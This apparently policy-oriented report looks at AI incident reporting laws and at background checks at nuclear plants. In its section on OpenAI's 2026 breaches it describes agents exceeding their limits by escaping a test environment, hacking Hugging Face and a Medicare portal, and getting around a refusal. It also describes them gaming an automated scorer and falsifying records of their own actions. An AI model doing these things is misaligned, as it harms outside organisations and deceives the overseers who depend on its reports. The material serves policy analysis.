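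The main difficulty is investigating the reports, not reading them. At five minutes each, about 100 full-time employees could read two million reports in a year, which a national health service could afford. Investigating each report for even one hour would take more than 1,200 employees, and many incidents need days of investigation.

One response is to ask for fewer reports, as the NRC did in 2000. This saves work, but minor events can matter if they recur. INPO kept the reports it had judged insignificant in a searchable file so that a reviewer could notice if the same small fault appeared at several plants.

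Another approach is to collect many reports and study only a few closely, which makes it important to choose the right ones. The NHS gave priority to deaths and severe harm. A similar rule would have ranked Davis-Besse near the bottom, since nobody was hurt and the reactor was undamaged. INPO's reviewers looked instead for features such as several failures at once, or a single cause that could disable more than one system. INPO's approach seems better for AI labs, because a harmless failure in a test may be the only warning before the same failure happens where it could cause harm.

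Defenders of large databases also point out that a report can be useful without a national alert. A ward that learns it has mixed up two similar-looking drugs can store them on separate shelves the same day. This is a good reason to keep local reporting easy, but it doesn't justify sending every report to a national team that can't act on most of them.

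## Reporting AI incidents: OpenAI's breaches of 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI found no evidence that the Medicare agent had seen patients' records. The two breaches are therefore hard to classify under the new laws on AI incident reporting, which mostly define incidents by injury or enormous damage.

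### From breach to announcement

| Step | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | July 11–13 |
| Discovery by OpenAI | By August 12 | July 19–20 |
| OpenAI's notice to the victim | September 10 | July 20 |
| First known notice to a government | September 10, because the victim was a government agency | By July 16, from Hugging Face to law enforcement |
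| Publication | September 24, by Australia's prime minister | July 16, by Hugging Face; July 21, by OpenAI |

OpenAI found the June Medicare breach only because of the later Hugging Face attack. That attack led it to review billions of past agent runs, and its security team had documented the Medicare breach by August 12, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

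It emailed the news at 2:42 a.m. to a public address for reporting security problems. Staff found the email the next afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on September 15, rated the impact as low and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of it four days later.

Announcing the breach, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying that at that stage nobody believed personal information had been accessed. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that incident reports should be prompt, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was not good enough (The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, relaying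 the broadcaster ABC). His criticism of the timing and the address is justified, but OpenAI's email was fairly specific about what the agent had done, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

The announcement came 97 days after the breach, and 83 of those days passed before OpenAI sent its email. Australian officials also wanted some control over the timing. On September 18, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The portal had been offline for three days by then, but his staff were still checking the logs for other activity.

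News of the Hugging Face breach travelled much faster, mainly because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face published a notice on July 16 and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this to July 16.)

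On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its own systems. While investigating, its staff found login details belonging to Hugging Face users, and on July 20 they told Hugging Face, which had already cancelled two of them. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack, and OpenAI announced this the following day. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that roughly ten days passed between the intrusion and this confirmation.

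OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw signs that agents were getting onto the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious behaviour in the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised no need to stop it. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken over a piece of internal software. They shut it down and made some changes. Similar tests resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

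OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Its leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood how significant the agents' activity was. Before the TWA crash and Three Mile Island, people who could have acted on a warning also already had it. A law that covered near misses might have helped, since someone filling in a form on July 5 would have had to explain why the tests could safely restart.

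### What the three laws require

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring companies that develop advanced AI models to report incidents. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later and largely adopts California's definition of an incident.

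| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
| What counts | Access to, tampering with or theft of model weights that causes death or injury; loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Much the same | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment |
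| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 to 15 days, including 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
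| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Apparently similar to California's | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's column covers general-purpose models that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk, which fall under the reporting duty in Article 55. The Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. A company that didn't sign still has to report without undue delay, but has no fixed number of days to aim for.

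California requires only four things in a first report, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can file an amended report if it learns more. This partly answers the Frontier Model Forum's complaint that short deadlines lead to wrong explanations, since a company can meet California's deadline without explaining the cause.

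The state can pass these reports to its legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it must first strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. From 2027 it must also publish an annual summary with the companies' identities removed, or at least send it to the legislature and governor. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on January 1, 2027. Because there are so few labs, readers may still be able to guess which one an incident involved.

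All of these rules require labs to report to regulators. None requires a lab to tell the organisation its agent broke into, although other laws may, for example if personal data leaks. California's list of recipients doesn't include foreign governments either. Even a prompt report about the Medicare portal could have stayed with California officials while the portal in Australia remained open to other intruders.

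### Whether OpenAI had to report the breaches

The dates below count from July 20 for Hugging Face and from August 12 for Medicare. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by August 12 at the latest.

| Law | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Doubtful; due August 4 if the breach qualifies | Probably nothing due; August 27 if it had qualified |
| RAISE Act | Nothing due, as the law wasn't in effect; July 23 if it had applied and the breach qualified | Nothing due; August 15 on the same assumptions |
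| EU AI Act and code | Doubtful; July 25 under the code if the breach qualifies | Probably nothing due; August 17 under the code if it had qualified |

Under California's law, the Hugging Face breach could count as a reportable incident only if a model deceived its developer, the deception happened outside a test designed to elicit it, and it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Whether the breach meets each of these conditions is arguable.

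METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that some agents had falsified records of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. According to Greenblatt (2026), in the same report, the agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer of their test and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. OpenAI's lawyers could compare this to cheating in an exam, though a regulator could respond that OpenAI was the examiner being cheated.

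The exception for tests probably doesn't help OpenAI, because this test was designed to measure hacking skills, not deception or escape. As for the last part, the law's list of catastrophic risks includes cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, but only if they could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An attack by hundreds of agents on a real company arguably makes such a disaster more likely, though this one fell far short of that scale. A cautious company would have filed a report, but it might have argued that the 15 days started only when someone discovered the deception, if the deception is what made the breach reportable.

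The public can't look up whether OpenAI filed a report with the state, since these reports are exempt from records requests. OpenAI (2026) announced the breach in a blog post on July 21, before any of the deadlines in the table, but that doesn't count as a report to the state. The post describes contacts with Hugging Face, a software supplier and other affected services, but doesn't mention notifying any government body.

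It is unclear whether the EU's rules required OpenAI to report the breach. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing of a model before it goes on the market, and OpenAI describes the model behind most of the attack as an internal prototype that it never intended to release. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, but Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. It is also unclear whether the breach did "serious harm to property". The code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches suggests that its drafters expected companies to report cyberattacks, but a voluntary code can't widen the Act's definition. Even if OpenAI missed a deadline in July, the EU had no power to fine it until August.

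The Medicare breach is easier to classify. OpenAI probably didn't have to report it under any of the three laws, because the agent injured no one when it got around a block to read files on an outdated portal, and nothing published suggests that it deceived OpenAI. According to The Insider, Australian government sources also thought it unlikely that the company had broken Australian law. A taskforce is looking for gaps in the country's reporting rules, and the government plans to pass AI safety legislation in 2027.

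New York's law might have covered both breaches if the state had kept the version its legislature passed in 2025. That version counted a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request, as an incident if this provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final law dropped this clause and moved closer to California's, which gave companies more consistent definitions across the two states.

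### Who investigated the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research for an outside account of how its agents had behaved. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, who was under contract to METR. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July. After they questioned how it had selected the data and pointed out that some was missing, it let them return twice in August, bringing the total to six days.

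They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. METR took no payment, but it used free model access from OpenAI that it values at roughly $400,000. OpenAI separately hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

The investigation was narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it could cover only July 7 to July 13. METR says the official scope started on June 26, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed were from July 7 or later. The scope included seven questions, all about the agents' behaviour. METR couldn't examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well OpenAI had investigated the breach, or the damage agents did to OpenAI's own systems afterwards. It also didn't see OpenAI's technical report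 before publication, so it couldn't confirm the report's contents.

Even so, the outsiders improved on the first explanation. In July, OpenAI wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. In August, METR concluded that the models seemed to be looking mainly for how the scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them. This difference matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers better wouldn't stop an agent that is trying to trick the scorer.

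OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed METR to publish no more than thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The private version had more than a hundred, so METR paraphrased others. METR says that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions. METR also admits that it was aware while drafting that a bad experience might discourage labs from inviting outsiders next time.

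Several readers criticized the terms of the investigation. In comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one objected that the team was much too small and hadn't been able to run the main model involved. (OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.) Another argued that a report subject to such broad redaction rights wasn't independent, and wanted the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have.

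The commenters also pointed out that METR had relied heavily on GPT-5.6 to read the transcripts, even though GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. One of METR's analysis agents described a plainly malicious act in misleadingly mild terms, although METR found no evidence that it did so on purpose. Relying on GPT-5.6 this way is a serious weakness, and money and access alone wouldn't fix it, because three people can't read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days. Using models from several companies and comparing their accounts might help.

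METR has since called for a more demanding process. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants labs to track incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. Those researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR's later position inside Anthropic comes closer to this, but covers only one lab.

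### How other labs' incidents came to light

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests. Anadolu Agency reported the disclosure in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest case dated from April, so the public learned of it at least three months later, a delay much like the one Albanese complained about.

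Google's case is much less clear. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a short Ukrainian news item, mentions that a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May 2026. It calls this the first known case of its kind, which doesn't fit with Anthropic's cases from April unless "first known" means the first that people found out about. A single sentence in a secondary source isn't enough to compare Google's handling of the incident with anyone else's.

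The number of incidents Meta announces also doesn't measure how open it is. A lab may announce few incidents because its agents behave well, because it gives them less freedom, or because it hasn't looked for any. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, which suggests that the problem extends beyond the companies with the worst headlines.

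Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that labs have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them. Hugging Face noticed its attacker, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records. If the victim doesn't notice and the lab doesn't search its records, an incident may never become public. A reporting deadline that starts on discovery doesn't solve this, and could make a lab slightly less keen to look.

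OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents on September 16, in which it promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". News reports described a timetable of six business days for incidents that were ready to disclose and twelve for those that needed a minor investigation. Two days after the framework was published, an Australian official worried about its consequences and wanted to know whether the timetable covered the Medicare breach, which Albanese eventually announced himself.

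### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how it tested them. OpenAI had called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Bonta considers it "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

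California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. His public statement called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. "Lost control" might cover anything from an agent briefly opening a forbidden website to one breaking into a company.

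Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, California knows roughly how many times OpenAI lost control of its agents, but not what most of those agents did.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He cited the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising agents that depart from their instructions. He also said the company would keep working constructively with Bonta's office (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

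Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to OpenAI's report, its own monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, and it contacted Hugging Face before either company had made the connection. The allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks fits the report rather well.

The lawsuit's two claims rest on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither directly accuses OpenAI of failing to file a report under SB 53. Bonta wants court-ordered changes, the surrender of any profits from unlawful practices, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. At that rate, 80 violations would cost each defendant $200,000, although a court might not count one violation per incident. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests its models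 would matter far more than a penalty of that amount. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

Lawyers at other labs will probably notice that a candid incident report can be used against the lab that files it. SB 53 keeps reports from the public, but it also gives the attorney general, who enforces the law, a role in passing them on. American aviation avoided this problem by having NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, collect the reports. California has so far set up a similar reporting system without keeping the reports from the enforcer.

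### What the AI Incident Database can and can't collect

Researchers who want to compare incidents across companies often start with the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. When someone submits a link to a news story or another public document, an editor checks that it meets the database's criteria, then creates a numbered incident entry or adds the document to an existing one. Fifty articles about the Hugging Face incident should therefore count as one incident with fifty reports.

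This works best for events that journalists cover. The Medicare breach couldn't have entered the database until late September, three months after it happened, because nothing public existed to link to before then. Most of the 80 cases in the California complaint may still be missing for the same reason, and a sentence giving their total isn't detailed enough to create separate entries. The warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June became public only because a disaster followed. If the agents had failed to reach Hugging Face, the database would probably have no record of them.

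Early entries also need revision. Hugging Face's notice of July 16 described an attack by an unknown party. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company published a fuller timeline on July 27, later corrected the length of the attack, and on July 30 corrected its account of which third parties had been involved. Someone who counted AI incidents in mid-July and never checked again would have recorded the wrong culprit or none at all.

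As with hospital reports, the number of entries per company is a poor guide to safety. OpenAI may have more entries than its competitors because it searched billions of old runs, or because journalists were already writing about it. Only the labs have the records that could show whether a higher count reflects worse safety.

### Whether the published reports gave away capabilities

The 2024 report rated the downside of sharing incident reports as high, partly because they might alert other labs to new capabilities. OpenAI's first announcement, in July 2026, did this by revealing that it had an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and that its models could break into a well-defended company without human direction. Its technical report in August added that hundreds of agents had coordinated their work, and that a related model belonged to the same family as OpenAI's next release,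 Astra.

Competitors learned less from this than it might seem. OpenAI had already publicised GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking ability, citing tests by the UK AI Security Institute, and labs regularly advertise what their models can do. Competitors also can't learn how to train such a model just from knowing that it can organise an attack, and OpenAI kept the training method private. METR's report omits some quantities and much of the agents' reasoning because OpenAI considered them intellectual property, but METR could still publish its main conclusions.

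The reports may have helped attackers more than defenders. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, describes Hugging Face's timeline as "extremely detailed" and thinks it also serves as a crash course in modern security. OpenAI expects criminals to start using groups of agents in the same way. But defenders need to know what to prepare for, and OpenAI told the supplier of the flawed software about the weaknesses so it could fix them. Whether publishing so much detail was worthwhile depends on how many organisations have since improved their defences, which nobody appears to have measured.

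The Medicare disclosures showed that an agent had got around a refusal on an old website and read aggregate statistics and internal file names. Other governments could learn from them that research agents may attack a site that refuses them, but a competitor would gain no technical advantage.

So the fear is justified for some incidents, mostly when their details are published. Merely disclosing that an incident occurred can reveal a capability, and redaction can't hide that if the incident is as dramatic as the attack on Hugging Face. But a lab can tell a regulator in confidence, tell the victim what it needs to repair, and publish a short account that leaves out the methods. A report on California's four-item form would have notified the state of the Hugging Face breach without revealing how to repeat it.

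## Background checks at nuclear plants and what they can detect

Audits and incident reports help an AI lab find weaknesses in its systems, but they do little to identify an engineer who might steal the model weights. American nuclear plants have a similar problem, because an employee who wanted to damage a reactor would already have access to the plant. The rules for vetting plant staff are public, and the companies that run the plants share the results with each other. Sharing results goes well beyond the kind of sharing covered in the 2024 report, which rated background checks as safe to share.

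### Who the rule covers and who decides

A nuclear plant's operator must find people trustworthy and reliable before letting them into the protected area without an escort. The rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, also covers armed guards, the officials who run the vetting, and people who never go near the reactor but could harm its safety or security through a computer. In January 2003 the NRC ordered plants to tighten their access programmes, and the present rule dates from 2009, according to the Federal Register's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009).

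The plant's operator, not the government, decides who gets access. A reviewing official at each plant weighs all the information and can't grant access until every step is complete, but can refuse it earlier if something disqualifying turns up. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Access Authorization* explains that no particular crime rules someone out and that applicants don't have to be American citizens. An operator can't refuse someone solely because of an arrest more than a year old whose outcome is unknown, or base its final decision on an arrest that ended in acquittal.

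### The checks before access

Applicants sign a consent form and disclose their personal history. They can withdraw their consent later, but this ends the application, and other operators can see that they withdrew. A false answer is sufficient reason to refuse them. The operator then carries out these checks:

| Check | What the operator does | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Validates the Social Security number, confirms a foreign applicant's immigration status and compares fingerprints | Someone using another person's name and clean record |
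| Employment | Questions employers from the past three years and asks what the applicant did while unemployed | Invented jobs, dismissals for misconduct, unexplained gaps |
| Credit | Reviews the applicant's full credit history | Financial fraud, or debts that could make a bribe tempting |
| References | Asks people outside the applicant's family and household about their reliability | Problems that left no official record |
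| Criminal record | Sends fingerprints to the FBI and reviews the entire record | Past offences, including any under another name |
| Psychological assessment | Gives a standard test, then an interview with a psychologist or psychiatrist if the results raise concerns or the job is critical | Signs of a disorder that could make someone unreliable |
| Drugs and alcohol | Tests the applicant | Drug or alcohol abuse |

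For the employment check, the operator must contact every employer from the applicant's past year, however short the job. For the two years before that, it needs to contact only the employer where the applicant worked longest in each month. If an employer doesn't answer within three business days, the operator records this and finds another source. Because the check covers only three years, the operator might never contact a company that quietly dismissed the applicant for stealing four years ago. If that company didn't call the police, the theft wouldn't appear in the criminal record either.

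These steps are public, but some of the criteria for judging the results are not. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Power Plant Access Authorization Program* (2014), the industry's guidance for operators, refers them to a restricted supplement for additional criteria, including some for deciding whether misconduct at work makes someone untrustworthy. An AI lab could likewise publish its list of checks but keep its criteria secret.

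### Checks on people who already have access

Everyone with access must watch for worrying behaviour in their colleagues and report it. They must pass an exam on what to look for, and take refresher training or another exam about once a year. When someone reports a concern, the reviewing official reassesses the colleague, and must suspend or end the colleague's access during the inquiry if there is reason to doubt them.

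Supervisors also review each employee every year. A supervisor who rarely sees an employee must interview them, because a review by someone who barely knows them would reveal little. Employees must promptly report their own arrests, criminal charges and required court appearances, apart from minor matters such as speeding tickets. The official must consider the report on the day it arrives.

The operator repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years. For people in especially sensitive jobs, such as reactor operators, armed guards and network administrators, it repeats those checks at least every three years and the psychological assessment every five. Between checks, the operator relies on colleagues and supervisors to notice trouble, but they may not notice much if the employee behaves normally at work.

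Operators also limit where trusted people can go. At least every 31 days, a manager must review the list of people allowed into each vital area, which contains equipment essential to safety, and remove anyone who no longer needs to enter. An AI lab could review access to its model weights in the same way. This would reduce the damage that an insider could do if every background check had missed them.

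### The database that operators share

Nuclear plants need many temporary workers when they shut a reactor down for refuelling or maintenance. At the St. Lucie plant in Florida, the workforce can more than double. The same workers may go from plant to plant, so operators save a lot of time by relying on checks another operator has completed. They look these up in the Personnel Access Data System (PADS), a shared database the Nuclear Energy Institute runs.

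Under the Institute's 2014 guidance, the minimum database entry for someone with access consists mainly of dates, such as when the operator granted access, reviewed the criminal record and completed the psychological evaluation. It also names the company that holds the supporting records. If an operator refuses someone, the entry gives the date and names the company that has more information, but needn't include the reason. Another operator can ask for the reason if the applicant has signed a release. The minimum entry therefore omits the most sensitive details, although Courthouse News' *Nuclear Plant Loses Access to Background Check Database* says the database includes information on criminal histories, psychological evaluations and drug tests.

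A person refused access at one plant may apply at others, but can't enter their protected areas, even with an escort, unless an operator vets them from the beginning and reaches a different conclusion. The guidance tells operators to check visitors against the database every day.

A dispute in 2018 showed how much power the operator of the PADS database has. NextEra, the parent company of Florida Power & Light, left the Nuclear Energy Institute after disagreeing with it over energy policy, and lost access to PADS. The utility sued, saying it would have to vet workers from scratch and that the Institute had demanded an extra $860,000. The Institute said it was still supplying the information NextEra needed to comply with federal rules. A judge sided with the Institute later that year, according to a news report that the forum user hamsamich reposted in *Nuclear Trade Group Gets Quick Win In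 Database Access Suit*.

The utility had made contingency plans and said its next shutdown would go ahead on time, so the immediate harm was probably small. But if AI labs set up such a database, they should agree in advance that a company can keep using it after leaving the industry body that runs it.

### Privacy and correcting mistakes

An operator needs an applicant's written consent to disclose the information it has collected, except to the NRC, under a court order, or to staff who need it for their work. Applicants can review this information and correct mistakes. Operators must also vet the people who handle the files and have independent auditors examine the whole access programme roughly every two years.

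A company that learns something new about a worker must update the shared information. If the news counts against the worker, the company must, on the same day, tell every operator where the worker has access. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, if a worker temporarily loses access because a check is delayed through no fault of their own, the operator may not record this as a refusal of access. The operator must also remove any trace of the loss from the worker's records once the check comes back clean.

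A person who is refused access can learn why, add information and ask for a review by managers who weren't involved in the decision, but can't have access in the meantime. The 2014 guidance offers a further appeal only to some workers who lose access they already had. A panel of three people, one from the operator, one representing the worker and one independent, decides by majority. The operator must accept the decision unless doing so would break the regulations. The worker pays half the cost, which may put some people off. The NRC doesn't routinely review individual refusals.

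Sharing vetting results in the nuclear industry required detailed rules and a regulator that inspects the programmes and can see the records. AI labs that voluntarily exchanged the names of rejected applicants would have neither, so a mistake could more easily shut someone out of the AI industry.

### Criminal records and behaviour at work

Vetting is worthwhile only if what it uncovers helps predict how a person will behave. Criminal records are the easiest to study, and some of the best evidence comes from the American armed forces. They normally reject people convicted of felonies (serious crimes) but can make exceptions, and made more of them during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

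In *Does a Criminal Past Predict Worker Performance?*, Lundquist, Pager and Strader used military records to follow 1.3 million people who enlisted between 2002 and 2009. About 5,000 of them had felony records, according to The Society Pages (2016). UMass Amherst, where Lundquist works, reports that these recruits were no more likely than others to leave because of poor performance. They were 32% more likely to reach the rank of sergeant than similar recruits without felony records. But the military discharged 6.6% of them for breaking the law, compared with 5% of the others.

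At those rates, if the military enlisted 5,000 people with felony records, it would discharge 330 of them for an offence, about 80 more than among 5,000 recruits without a felony record. Rejecting all 5,000 would prevent those cases, but it would also exclude 4,670 people whom the military would not have discharged for an offence. A felony record therefore helps predict future offences, but far too weakly to justify rejecting everyone who has one.

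The military had also chosen these recruits carefully. Recruiters considered each applicant's age at the time of the offence and its circumstances, along with qualifications, references and an interview, and a senior officer had to approve each felony case. The results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if an employer ignored criminal records altogether. Military life is also much more closely supervised than most jobs. Earlier military studies that Lundquist and colleagues cite had mixed results. One found no difference in how many recruits left early, while another found that Marines with felony records were 17% more likely to leave as unsuitable.

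Civilian evidence is similar. Northwestern University researchers found that employers were generally no more likely to fire people with criminal records than other workers in low-skilled white-collar jobs. The exception was sales, where workers with records were slightly more likely to be fired for misconduct, according to the ABA Journal's *Are former offenders more likely to be fired for misconduct?* The age of a record also matters. Lundquist and colleagues cite research showing that a person's risk of another offence falls steadily after an arrest, until it is almost the same as everyone else's.

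None of these studies measured sabotage or the theft of secrets, which are the main worries at a nuclear plant or an AI lab. A careful spy may well have no criminal record and excellent performance reviews.

### Spies who had passed their checks

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) examines 209 Americans known to have committed espionage or related offences. Herbig wrote it for a Defense Department research centre, using mainly public sources.

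| Clearance when the spying began | People |
|---|---|
| Held a security clearance | 138 |
| Held none | 62 |
| Unknown | 9 |

About two-thirds of the spies held a clearance when they started spying. More had probably passed the government's vetting at some point, because ten of the 62 without a clearance gave away secrets from memory and had presumably held one earlier. Another 21 had an accomplice with access to secrets.

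Herbig's figures show that a clearance doesn't guarantee loyalty, but they don't show that vetting fails two-thirds of the time. People with clearances have more secrets to sell, so spies will be concentrated among them even if vetting works well. Herbig didn't compare the spies with people who held clearances and stayed loyal, and nobody knows how many would-be spies the government turned away.

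Age helps to explain why. Of the people who began spying in 1990 or later, 51% were at least 40, compared with 24% in each of the two earlier periods. Many had probably been working for years by then, and a check at hiring couldn't have detected a plan they hadn't made yet.

Benjamin Bishop, a retired army officer, was 59 and held a top secret clearance when he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a conference in Hawaii. They began an affair, and he gave her classified information about nuclear war plans and missile defence. He was required to declare his foreign contacts, so he changed her name on the form to a man's. Self-reporting rules don't work well against someone who is prepared to lie.

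In other cases, the employee was already a spy when hired, so there was something for a background check to find. Cuba had recruited Ana Montes before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, where she became its top official on Cuba. Her training included practice for lie detector tests, and she spied for about 17 years. Cuba told Kendall Myers, another recruit, to look for a job with access to secrets, and he found one at the State Department. Checks at hiring didn't stop either of them, and later checks didn't expose them for many years.

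### An illustrative example with 5,000 employees

Even a background check that picks out future misusers of access better than chance will mostly flag honest people, because such insiders are so rare. In an invented example, an AI lab has 5,000 employees, five of whom will eventually misuse their access. A check flags 20% of those five (one person) and 5% of everyone else (about 250 people).

The check would flag one of the five insiders and 5% of the other 4,995 employees, or about 250 people. Only one in 251 flagged employees, or 0.4%, would therefore be an insider. This is four times the average risk of 0.1%, so a flag is informative. But if the lab dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose about 250 honest employees to remove one insider, and the other four insiders would remain.

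The results look much better if a flag only leads to further inquiry, such as an interview and calls to former colleagues. Suppose this inquiry identifies half of the insiders who reach it and wrongly condemns 2% of the honest people. Flagging someone would then do much less harm, so the lab could also start with a more sensitive check that flags 40% of insiders and 15% of others.

| | Dismiss everyone flagged | Inquire first | Inquire first, with a more sensitive check |
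|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders flagged | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Honest people flagged | 250 | 250 | 749 |
| Insiders removed, on average | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Honest people removed | 250 | 5 | 15 |

With the more sensitive check, the lab removes as many insiders as it would by dismissing everyone flagged, but it removes only 15 honest people instead of 250. To do this, it has to carry out about 750 inquiries. At ten hours each, they take 7,500 hours, or roughly a year's work for four people. Inquiries may become faster, since the American agency that handles clearances says AI is cutting background checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*), but faster inquiries aren't necessarily more accurate.

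An investigation helps only if it finds something new. If a lab flags an engineer for large debts and the investigator only confirms the debts, the lab is no closer to knowing whether the engineer would steal. The investigator might instead learn that the debts came from a child's medical bills, or that the engineer has recently been paying them off with money from an unknown source.

### Deterrence and false identities

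This arithmetic covers only people who go through the check, so it leaves out anyone the check deterred from applying. Someone who forged a degree or was fired for theft may choose a company that asks fewer questions. Deterrence could be among the main benefits of background checks, but it is very hard to measure because people rarely report that a check kept them from applying. The checks can also deter honest applicants who dislike handing over their financial and psychological history.

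Identity checks are left out too, and they are much more reliable than attempts to predict behaviour. A Social Security number either belongs to the applicant or doesn't, so a careful check should produce few false alarms. The other steps also depend on confirming identity, since a clean criminal record is no use if it belongs to someone else. For a lab with a limited budget, confirming identities and past jobs is probably the best place to start.

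### What wrongful exclusion costs

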